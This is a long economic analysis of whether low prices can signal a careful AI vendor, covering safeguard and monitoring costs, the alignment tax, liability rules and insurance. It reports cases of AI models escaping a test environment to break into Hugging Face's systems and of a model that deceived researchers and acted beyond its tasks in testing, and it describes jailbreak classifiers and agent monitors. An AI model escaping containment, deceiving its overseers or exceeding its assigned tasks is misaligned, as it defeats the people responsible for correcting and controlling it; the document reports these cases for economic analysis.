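None of these experiments reproduced the market in which Heinsalu expects a low price to be a sign of good quality. All the sellers in a given market had the same costs, and good quality cost them more than bad. In the repair game, a seller who gives each customer the right repair spends 4 on average, while one who always skimps spends 2. A seller who charges 3 for every repair can therefore make money only by skimping. Customers who learned from experience that very low prices were a bad sign would have been right, and this would not contradict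 Heinsalu's model.

In Huck's market, low prices would not have signaled good quality even if the costs had been reversed. Good items cost sellers 30 points and poor ones 5, and sellers had to charge at least 40. If good items had cost 5 and poor ones 30, a seller of poor items could still have made a profit at every allowed price. An experiment to test the signal would have to allow prices below the cost of a poor item.

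Sellers in these experiments also chose what to supply after a customer had arrived. In Heinsalu's model, quality is fixed before sellers set prices, so a price can reveal it. An AI vendor has trained its model before it quotes a price, but it can still remove a filter or start storing customers' documents after the contract is signed. The experiments are therefore a better guide to safeguards that a vendor can drop later, while Heinsalu's model is a better guide to those built in from the start.

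The results make the model's account of price competition plausible, but its account of buyers' reasoning is doubtful. Sellers undercut one another until prices were close to the lowest level allowed, as Heinsalu assumes, and buyers moved quickly to cheaper sellers. But Huck's buyers favoured low prices even though sellers' records were on the screen, and Mimra's went back to sellers who had cheated them. People who choose the cheapest vendor out of habit would reward careful and careless vendors alike for undercutting their rivals.

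### Funds, cloth and cars

Studies of real industries suggest that better products can cost less to supply, but they provide little evidence about what buyers infer from prices. Heinsalu cites Gil-Bazo and Ruiz-Verdú (2009) on mutual funds, Bloom and colleagues (2013) on cotton weaving, and Nelson and colleagues (2009) on medical innovations as examples of higher quality going with lower cost.

A mutual fund's fee comes out of the investor's return, so the saving from a low fee is easy to mistake for a signal of the manager's skill. If two funds both earn 7 per cent before fees, and one charges 0.5 per cent and the other 1.5, their investors get 6.5 and 5.5 per cent. The cheaper fund is the better purchase even though its fee is no evidence of its manager's skill. The fee would be a signal only if cheaper funds also did better before fees and investors chose them for that reason. A correlation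 between fees and returns can show that cheaper funds did better before fees, but not why investors chose them.

Cotton weaving supports Heinsalu's argument that good management both lowers costs and improves quality. A mill that makes fewer flaws spends less on mending and wastes less yarn. But buyers can unroll the cloth and look for flaws before paying, so they don't need to infer quality from the price. The example is therefore evidence that better producers can have lower costs, but not that their prices signal quality. The same is true of another of Heinsalu's examples, Amazon, which delivers faster than smaller online shops at a lower cost per package, because customers can see the delivery date before they order.

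Cars are a better test, because a buyer can't tell how often a new car will break down. Heinsalu cites a 1997 article by Vasilash reporting that more reliable cars cost less to assemble than others in the same category, such as compacts. The low prices and maintenance costs of cars from Toyota and other East Asian manufacturers also support this.

Heinsalu also compared prices with an index of repairs for 40 car models on sale in the United States in 2015. More expensive models tended to need slightly more repairs, but the relationship was not statistically significant. With only 40 models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.31 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the sample was too small to detect a modest relationship. The sample also included only models among the 100 most reliable, which left out the cars that would have shown the largest differences.

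Heinsalu argues that a correlation close to zero fits the model, because careful and careless firms charge almost the same price. This is not quite right for the statistic he used, a rank correlation, which depends on the order of the prices and not on the gaps between them. It would be strong even if the more reliable car were always just one cent cheaper.

Other differences between cars could hide a gap that small. A large car with a powerful engine may cost $20,000 more than a small one for reasons unrelated to reliability, and Heinsalu's comparison doesn't separate those reasons from reliability. The correlation would then be close to zero whether or not prices contained any information about reliability. Buyers can also look up repair records like the ones Heinsalu used, so even a strong link between low prices and reliable cars would not show that buyers learned about reliability from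 the price.

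## What safety work costs and saves an AI vendor

A low price can signal a careful AI vendor only if care lowers the vendor's full unit cost. Care adds to that cost through safeguards that run on every request, and reduces it by preventing failures the vendor would have to fix.

Suppose two vendors each spend $2.00 on computing to serve a million tokens. The careful one also spends 10 cents on safeguards. Incidents such as data leaks and wrongly deleted files cost the careful vendor an average of 5 cents per million tokens and the careless one 20 cents.

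| Per million tokens | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Safeguards | $0.10 | none |
| Incidents | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Full unit cost | $2.15 | $2.20 |

Between $2.15 and $2.20, only the careful vendor makes money. It is cheaper only because its safeguards cost less than the 15 cents they save. If they cost more than that, or 7.5 per cent of the serving cost, the careless vendor would be cheaper and a low price would be a warning sign. These amounts are invented, but published overheads for real safeguards vary, and some are below 7.5 per cent while others are above it.

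### Safeguards that run on every request

Some of the most detailed figures are for Anthropic's classifiers, which read conversations with its Claude models and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent. That version raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent, while the new one raises them by about 1 per cent.

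*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cost of screening fell. The researchers first had one classifier read each answer together with the question, which caught more attacks but cost 50 per cent more than the original system. They then had a small model screen all traffic and pass only the most suspicious tenth to a model about three times as large. Finally, they replaced the small model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces while writing its answer. On a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger model.

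The next table repeats the cost comparison above for each system. It uses an overhead of 23.7 per cent for the original system and leaves the cost of incidents unchanged, so the careless vendor's cost is still $2.20.

| System | Overhead | Careful vendor's full unit cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.7% | $2.52 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 35.6% | $2.76 | 0.0089 |
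| Small model, then larger one | 6.6% | $2.18 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then larger model | 0.8% | $2.07 | 0.0051 |

Better engineering cut this safeguard's cost from well above the 7.5 per cent threshold to well below it, and made the safeguard harder to defeat. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result for Google's models. Its probes performed better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8 per cent of cases to a language model reduced errors further.

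The percentages are approximate. For the original system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the overhead by counting the tokens each classifier would read and pricing them at Anthropic's public rates, which include a profit margin. The 1 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. Nearly all the cost comes from the separate classifier, which costs the same even if the model it guards is cheaper. If the guarded model cost a fifth as much to run, the overhead would be about 5 per cent. Vendors of small, cheap models therefore have the most to gain from leaving out such safeguards.

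A more serious problem with treating low prices as a sign of safety is that these classifiers prevent harm to strangers, and that harm costs the vendor little unless a court or regulator makes it pay. The classifiers add 2 cents per million tokens to the vendor's costs and may save it almost nothing. The vendor can easily afford them, but they don't help it charge less than a rival without them.

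Monitoring an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, can cost much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Because the probes use so little computing, the investigators probably account for most of the overhead. If an alert reaches staff and they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

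At that rate, the careful vendor in the example would spend 40 cents on safeguards and have a full unit cost of $2.45. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the figure covers internal research and that OpenAI told reporters it would not pass the cost on to customers. The cost of monitoring research doesn't increase with sales, so it doesn't affect the lowest price OpenAI could charge, but applying the same monitoring to customers' requests would raise that price.

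Safeguards are also more expensive when a vendor has run out of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 to keep enough capacity for existing ones. Suppose the careful vendor sells a million tokens for $3.00 and has no idle chips. Its safeguards use 5 per cent as much computing as the request, so they take up capacity that could have earned 15 cents, instead of costing 10 cents in chip rental. They also save 15 cents on incidents, so the careful vendor no longer has an advantage.

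### Wrongly refused requests

When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the vendor loses goodwill and sometimes a sale. Anthropic reports that its original classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, and that its new system refuses 0.05 per cent, an 87 per cent drop. Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems side by side and found a smaller drop of about a third, because their rebuilt version of the original system refused 0.073 per cent of customers' requests. Both of their intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

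Even refusal rates this low can matter. If an average request uses 2,000 tokens, a million tokens is 500 requests. At a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent, the vendor refuses about two of them. If each refusal costs it 10 cents in complaints and lost business, refusals add 19 cents per million tokens, more than the careful vendor saves on incidents. At 0.05 per cent, they add 2.5 cents. A vendor that used a cruder filter to cut its computing overhead could easily lose the saving through refusals.

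### What safety training does to capability

Safety training happens before a vendor sells anything, so its direct cost is fixed. It can still raise the cost of each job if it makes the model worse at useful work. Researchers call this loss of ability the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a negative tax means the model improved.

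The alignment tax varies a great deal between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares scores at two alignment strengths for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Test | Llama, weaker alignment | Llama, stronger alignment | Qwen, weaker alignment | Qwen, stronger alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
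| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The number of attempts a model needs for each correct answer gives one estimate of what such losses cost. If users notice every wrong answer and each new attempt has the same chance of success, Qwen needs 1.22 attempts per correct mathematics answer with weaker alignment and 1.53 with stronger alignment. This 26 per cent increase would add 51 cents to a serving cost of $2.00. For Llama, the increase is 4 per cent, or about 8 cents. Buyers who compare prices per million tokens would miss this cost, because extra attempts increase the number of tokens they buy, not the price of each token.

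*Safety Tax* (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found that reasoning training made models less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three benchmarks. Training models to refuse harmful requests directly restored more safety than training them on examples of safe reasoning, but it also lowered accuracy more. The paper concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when reasoning training and safety training are done one after the other.

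Later work treats the tax more as a property of particular training methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are easy to add and reduce capability only slightly. But researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *SAVeR²* proposed making reasoning models safer, without making them less capable, by training them on moderately difficult problems with automatically checkable rewards.

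Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, because companies can mix in other data that preserves its abilities. The newer methods make that assumption more reasonable, but a vendor has to know how to use them. A poorly run vendor may lose more usefulness for the same amount of safety (a higher "alignment tax"). That would make low prices a better signal of care, because safety would cost skilled vendors less.

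### Delayed and cancelled releases

The largest visible burden of safety work in 2026 was delay. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and, by its account, restarted it on August 28.

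A month later, OpenAI cancelled a release altogether, confirming on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

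Delays are expensive because models don't stay on the market for long. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and probably didn't earn enough in that time to cover research spending from the four months before its launch. If a rival's next model would make a new model obsolete on a fixed date, delaying the launch by a month could shorten the new model's useful life by a quarter.

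Testing before release, delays and safety documentation are all fixed costs, so they don't directly raise the lowest price the vendor can profitably charge. Cunningham and colleagues' attack tests on their final classifier system took an estimated 1,736 hours. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on the most advanced models.

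Delay can raise unit cost indirectly by keeping an older, less efficient model in service. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed by some weeks, is more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a new model costs $1.60 per million tokens to serve and the one it replaces costs $2.00. A vendor that delays the new model by a month for extra tests spends an extra 40 cents per million tokens that month. If its sales are steady, the extra cost averages about 3 cents per million tokens over a year, or two-thirds of the careful vendor's 5-cent advantage.

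### What failures cost the vendor

Vendors publish much more about what safeguards cost than about what they save. The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how large a serious incident can be. OpenAI says the security work that followed brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no dollar amount. OpenAI also had outside organisations help investigate.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have cost less than the breach, but not by as much as one might expect. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to computing use, ten weeks of it uses as much computing as two weeks of the monitored work. If a breach led only to a two-week pause, monitoring would have to prevent about five breaches a year to save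 as much computing as it uses. The actual breach also delayed a release and took up engineers' time, which strengthens the case for monitoring, though OpenAI could reduce the loss by using some of the paused chips for other work.

The breach also happened during research. Its cost doesn't depend on how many tokens OpenAI sells, so preventing another breach like it wouldn't reduce OpenAI's unit cost. Safety work lowers unit cost only if it prevents failures that become more common as customers use the service more.

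The customer often bears the cost of ordinary unreliability. When a vendor charges by the token and its model gives a wrong answer, the customer pays again to retry, so the vendor may earn more until the customer leaves. Under a flat monthly subscription, the vendor pays for the retries. For example, a careless vendor's subscriber might use 100 million tokens a month, with 5 per cent of them going to retries that a more reliable model would have avoided. At a serving cost of $2.00 per million tokens, those retries cost the vendor $10 a month. The link between care and low cost is therefore likely to be stronger for subscriptions than for services sold by the token.

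The vendor pays for support cases under either arrangement. If each case costs $10 to handle, one extra case for every 67 million tokens accounts for the whole difference of 15 cents per million tokens in the cost of incidents. That is one case in about 33,000 requests of 2,000 tokens, so a modest difference in reliability could make the careful vendor cheaper.

Rare disasters add much less to the cost per token. Suppose a disaster would cost a vendor $100 million, and carelessness leads to one extra disaster every ten years, for an average cost of $10 million a year. If the vendor sells 2 billion units a year, each of a million tokens, that adds half a cent a unit, or a thirtieth of the 15 cents. If a low price reflected lower incident costs, buyers could therefore infer mainly that the service seldom failed in ordinary ways, and little about its protection against a rare leak of every customer's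 records.

But ordinary failures and disasters sometimes have the same cause. An agent that ignores instructions and acts beyond its task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing, would probably generate many small complaints and might occasionally do something as serious as breaking into another company. A vendor that fixed this behaviour to reduce complaints would also reduce the risk of disaster. Complaints would not prompt a vendor to prevent weapons misuse, because the customer who gets the dangerous answer has no reason to complain.

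### Does good engineering produce both?

Some evidence supports Heinsalu's argument that good management leads to both low costs and high quality. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost of their safeguards by more than 95 per cent and made them harder to defeat. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to OpenAI, significantly more resistant to jailbreaks.

But these are improvements within a single company over time. A low price signals safety only if vendors with lower costs are safer than their current competitors. If every vendor adopts the same published methods, all of them become cheaper and safer, and the differences between them may not change. Vendors that run their models themselves may have a longer-lasting advantage, because they have the access to a model's internal activity that a probe requires. Companies that resell another company's model usually lack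 this access and have to use separate classifiers, which cost more.

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that engineers who are good at making models capable don't necessarily make them safe. A less cautious company could have released it in October and sold it as an improvement. Buyers would have seen a more capable model delivered on time, but not the evidence of deception, which was in the company's internal tests.

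### Safety compared with other cost differences

Even if careful vendors have slightly lower costs, other differences between vendors are probably much larger. OpenAI tracks its "compute margin", the share of revenue left after paying to run its models for paying users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* reports that this margin was 52 per cent at the end of 2024 and 70 per cent in October 2025, double its level in January 2024. These computing costs therefore fell from about 65 cents per dollar of revenue to 48 and then to 30.

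The last of these falls, by more than a third, took about ten months. Changes in prices and in the mix of customers probably explain some of it. If efficiency explained all of it, a vendor ten months behind would spend $2.00 to serve what an up-to-date rival serves for $1.25. That 75-cent difference is 15 times the careful vendor's 5-cent advantage. Scale also affects costs. A vendor that pays $2.00 per million tokens when its rented chips are busy 60 per cent of the time would pay only $1.50 if they were busy 80 per cent of the time.

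It can be hard to tell which vendor is more efficient even with inside information, and a buyer who sees only prices knows much less. Bergen (2025) cites a report that OpenAI had better compute margins than Anthropic on paid accounts, but Anthropic used its total server spending more efficiently.

Suppose half of all vendors are careful and their full unit costs average $2.15, while careless vendors average $2.20. Because of differences in chips, scale and model efficiency, vendors' costs vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 cents. If a buyer somehow learned that a vendor's unit cost was $1.70, the chance that the vendor is careful would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. If careful vendors' safeguards cost 2 cents instead of 10, lowering their average to $2.07, the chance would be 56 per cent. A low cost is strong evidence only when vendors are otherwise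 very similar. With the original averages and a standard deviation of 5 cents, a vendor with a unit cost of $2.10 would have an 82 per cent chance of being careful.

Cheaper computing could increase the share of costs that a vendor saves by being careful. Safeguards get cheaper as models do, but support cases and damaged customer relationships do not. If serving costs fell from $2.00 to 20 cents per million tokens, safeguards at 5 per cent would cost 1 cent. With incident costs unchanged, the full unit cost would be 26 cents for the careful vendor and 40 cents for the careless one. The careful vendor's cost would then be 35 per cent lower, compared with about 2 per cent lower in the original example.

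## Liability, fines and insurance as costs of carelessness

The harm a careless AI vendor does to others raises its own costs only if a court, regulator or insurer makes it pay. If the payments are large enough, the careless vendor has a higher full unit cost than a careful one, even when safety is expensive.

How large these costs need to be depends on the liability share, the fraction of the harm that the vendor has to pay for. Suppose a million tokens cost $2.00 to supply with care and $1.50 without it. Those tokens cause the buyer an average of 20 cents of harm if the vendor is careful and $1.20 if it is careless. Care is worthwhile here because it prevents an average of $1.00 of harm for an extra 50 cents.

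| Liability share | Careful vendor's full unit cost | Careless vendor's full unit cost | Extra that a buyer would pay for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 25% | $2.05 | $1.80 | $0.75 |
| 50% | $2.10 | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| 75% | $2.15 | $2.40 | $0.25 |
| 100% | $2.20 | $2.70 | nothing |

One half is the threshold above which the careful vendor can charge a price at which the careless one would lose money. Below it, the careless vendor can undercut the careful one.

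But a buyer that expects full compensation doesn't care which vendor is safer. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) shows that such a buyer ignores the expected harm when deciding how much to buy. A low price can therefore signal care to buyers who want it only if the liability share is between one half and one. The range is narrower if comparing vendors takes effort. With the earlier 10-cent search cost and even chance of finding a careful vendor, care must be worth more than 20 cents to a buyer, so the liability share must be below 80 per cent.

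### How liability changes the price of a safer product

*Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1995) studies a single firm whose buyers can't see how safe its product is. A high price signals safety when the firm's liability is small compared with what it saves by being less safe, and a low price signals safety when its liability is larger than that saving. If the two are equal, buyers can't infer safety from the price.

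A low price works as a signal of safety because it attracts many customers, each of whom might later claim compensation. A firm with a dangerous product can't afford that many claims.

Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a 2008 article, simplified the model to two levels of safety. If θ is the chance that a unit does no harm, the firm's full unit cost is

c(θ) = kθ + γ(1 − θ)

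where k measures how much production cost rises with safety and γ is what the firm expects to pay after an accident. The safer product has the lower full unit cost if γ is greater than k. In the example, suppose an accident costs a buyer $10 and happens on 2 per cent of the careful vendor's units and 12 per cent of the careless vendor's. Avoiding those 10 percentage points costs 50 cents, so k is $5, and the careful vendor is cheaper to run if vendors pay more than $5 of the $10.

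The next table applies the 2008 model to a single vendor with 1,000 possible buyers. The values they place on a unit that does no harm are spread evenly between $0 and $10.

| Liability share | Careless vendor's price | Careful vendor's price if buyers can see safety | Careful vendor's price if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.15 | $5.90 | $7.62 |
| 25% | $5.45 | $5.95 | $7.52 |
| 60% | $5.87 | $6.02 | $4.85 |
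| 75% | $6.05 | $6.05 | $5.21 |
| 90% | $6.23 | $6.08 | $5.67 |
| 100% | $6.35 | $6.10 | $6.10 |

In the last column, as in the earlier single-vendor examples, the careful vendor charges a price that a careless vendor would gain nothing by copying.

At a liability share of 60 per cent, buyers would pay more for the careful service if they could see safety. Because they can't, the careful vendor has to charge about a dollar less than the careless one. Above a share of about 98 per cent, the careless vendor's costs are so high that the careful vendor can charge its normal price without the careless vendor copying it.

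The switch from high to low prices is abrupt. The careful vendor charges $7.38 at a liability share of 49 per cent and $4.65 at 51 per cent. A buyer who is slightly wrong about how much compensation courts award could therefore draw exactly the wrong conclusion from a price.

The laboratory experiments suggest that not every buyer draws conclusions from prices. Daughety and Reinganum's 2008 model allows for a few buyers who always assume that the product is safe. These buyers make it more profitable to be openly careless, so a careless vendor is less tempted to copy a careful one. The careful vendor can then charge closer to its normal price. If a tenth of buyers always assume safety and the share is 75 per cent, the careful vendor's price rises from $5.21 to $5.26.

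### Whether it pays to become careful

Liability also affects how safe the firm makes its product. Without liability, a careful vendor in the example earns about $1,224 and a careless one $1,332, because the careful vendor loses many sales by charging $7.62. At a liability share of 75 per cent, the careful vendor earns about $1,451 and the careless one still earns $1,332.

In the 1995 model, the firm develops designs one at a time, and each attempt costs money and produces a random level of safety. When liability is high, the firm stops once a design is safe enough. Because buyers can't see how safe a product is, the firm would have to sell a safer one at a discount to prove that it was safer, so it stops sooner than it would if buyers could see safety. When liability is low, the firm may reject a design because it is too safe, and pay for more research to find a cheaper and more dangerous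 one.

Daughety and Reinganum also find that a firm facing high liability may want the government to set a minimum safety standard. A careful firm has to cut its price to distinguish itself from the least safe legal product, and it has to cut more when that product is less safe. Suppose a rule halves the difference between the two vendors, so that the careless one spends $1.75 and causes 70 cents of harm. At a liability share of 75 per cent, the careful vendor can then charge $5.42 instead of $5.21, and earns about $31 more. A careful AI vendor could therefore support regulation for commercial reasons.

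### Paying for proof instead of cutting the price

A careful vendor could also pay an outside body to test its product and publish the result. The 2008 article compares this kind of disclosure with signalling through price and finds that liability determines which is better for buyers.

With no liability, disclosure would let the careful vendor in the example lower its price from $7.62 to $5.90. Its profit would rise by about $298, and its buyers would gain $524. The vendor considers only its own gain, so it would refuse to pay $500 for a test worth $821 in total.

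With a liability share of 75 per cent, disclosure would let the vendor raise its price from $5.21 to $6.05. The vendor would gain about $70, and its buyers would lose about $362. The model therefore implies that disclosure is harmful here even if it is free, because buyers already learn from the low price that the vendor is careful.

Compulsory disclosure can help when liability is low. In the example, if half of all vendors are careful, making every vendor pay for a test is worth it when the test costs between $298 and about $411. Below $298, careful vendors would buy the test anyway, but requiring it can still help by making care more profitable. If the test costs $250 and only the careful vendor buys it, the careful vendor earns $1,271, less than the careless vendor's $1,332. If both have to buy it, the careless vendor's profit falls to $1,082.

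These results assume that a test reveals safety accurately and that buyers understand prices perfectly. Neither is true of AI services, so disclosure is probably more useful to AI buyers than the model implies, even when vendors face high liability.

The RISE Act of 2025, an American bill, would have protected AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, VentureBeat reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project advised on the draft, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, this loophole matters less than it seems to, because a vendor that bears enough of the liability reveals its safety through its price. If vendors bear only a small share, however, secrecy protects the careless ones.

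### Payments that don't go to the buyer

When the harm falls on strangers, liability can make a careful vendor's costs lower than a careless one's, but buyers still have no reason to pay more for safety. If all the harm in the example fell on strangers and vendors paid for 75 per cent of it, the careful vendor's full unit cost would still be 25 cents lower. Buyers who could compare prices for free would choose the careful vendor only because it was cheaper, but the average service would become safer.

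A low price is more useful as a signal if vendors compensate strangers but not their own customers. Suppose 40 per cent of the harm falls on the buyer, who gets no compensation, and 60 per cent on strangers, who are fully compensated. Then the careful vendor's full unit cost is $2.12 and the careless vendor's is $2.22. The buyer would also pay 40 cents more for care, because it bears its own losses.

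Fines have a similar effect because the money goes to the government rather than to buyers. If a regulator fined each vendor 60 per cent of the harm it did to its buyers, the careful vendor would be 10 cents cheaper to run and buyers would still pay an extra $1.00 for care. Fines therefore avoid the problem that full compensation creates, as long as regulators can find and measure the harm.

### Where the law stands

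The most important change to AI liability in Europe is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes suppliers liable for damage that defective products cause to people, but not to companies. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the directive covers AI systems and software supplied as a service. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the supplier was negligent.

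This difference matters for price signals. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, a vendor that takes the required care pays nothing when an accident happens, so liability gives it no cost advantage for being safer than the law requires. Under strict liability, the vendor saves money with every accident it prevents.

Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that a faulty update or a missing security update can make a manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. This rule fits AI services well, because vendors can change them after the customer has signed. But member states must write the directive into their own law, and Januschewsky found that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

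Business customers will gain less from the directive than consumers will. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. It cites JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The insurer choosing between two AI services could not use the directive to recover its own losses from a data leak. A claimant whose valid claim the system rejected would also have lost mostly money, which the directive doesn't cover. For these harms, the liability share depends on contracts and other laws.

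The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell a system. By late October, lawmakers were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

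Several US proposals would make AI companies pay for harm to third parties, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the strongest of three federal bills but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties for violations.

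Two narrower proposals appeared in October. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also backed liability, telling a House committee that it was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

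Because these proposals concern third parties, they would raise careless vendors' costs more than they would change what buyers will pay for safety. California's SB 53 has less effect on unit costs, because a penalty for failing to file a report doesn't depend on how many tokens the vendor sells. The law requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. According to a California State Senate press release, it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

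### Insurance can remove the difference in costs

A vendor that buys liability insurance replaces uncertain payouts with a premium. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the vendor is, insurance undoes the effect of liability on prices.

With a liability share of 75 per cent, the careful vendor in the example expects to pay 15 cents a unit in compensation and the careless one 90 cents. Suppose an underwriter can't tell them apart and insures both for 52.5 cents a unit, enough to cover its average payout if they sell the same amount. The careful vendor's full unit cost is then about $2.53 and the careless vendor's about $2.03. This 50-cent difference is the same as it would be without liability.

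An underwriter can limit this by making vendors pay part of each claim themselves. In the example, vendors would have to pay more than two-thirds of every claim before the careful one became cheaper. The underwriter could instead inspect vendors and charge the careless ones more, but then, like the buyer, it has to work out which ones are careless. It has some advantages over the buyer, since it can demand internal records and learn from many companies' claims. If it publishes which vendors it considers safe, buyers no longer need to judge safety from prices.

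Some insurers have chosen not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the vendor to pay its own claims, as Daughety and Reinganum assume in their 1995 model. This preserves the difference in costs between careful and careless vendors, provided both can afford to pay.

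### Indemnities in contracts

Contracts can shift the cost of carelessness from the vendor to the customer, or from the customer to the vendor. In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Because all four made this promise, it does little to distinguish them, and copyright claims reveal little about how carefully a vendor guards against data leaks or dangerous advice.

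A vendor may sometimes gain by accepting liability. Daughety and Reinganum's 2016 chapter considers products whose harm grows faster than their use, and lists privacy among its examples. Suppose a customer that sends q batches of records expects harm of q² cents. Ten batches do $1.00 of harm, an average of 10 cents a batch, but the tenth adds 19 cents. If the customer bears the harm, it will send the tenth batch only if the price is about 19 cents lower, and the vendor has to give that discount on all ten. Paying compensation instead would cost the vendor only 10 cents a batch on average. This argument assumes the customer knows how safe the service is.

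An indemnity can also run from the customer to the vendor. If the insurer agrees to reimburse its AI vendor for claims by strangers, those claims no longer raise the vendor's costs, and the careless vendor becomes cheaper again. The insurer then has a strong reason to want a careful vendor, but a low price is now a sign of carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would cancel contracts forcing others to indemnify developers of the most advanced AI and would ban liability waivers, but only for catastrophic harm.

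### Whether the payments are large enough

The careless vendor in the example saves 50 cents a unit in production. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a large vendor charging $3.00 a unit, the highest fine would be 9 cents a unit. Even if regulators imposed it every year, and only on careless vendors, it would not cancel the 50-cent saving. A 5 per cent chance of the highest fine each year would add less than half a cent a unit to the vendor's expected costs.

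Liability could matter more if safety is as cheap as the best recent safeguards suggest, because a difference of a few cents a unit might then decide which vendor has lower costs. But for a large company, a few cents a unit adds up to a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $33 billion a year. A careless vendor of that size would have to expect about $1.1 billion more in payouts each year than a careful one for its costs to be 10 cents higher per $3.00 of sales.

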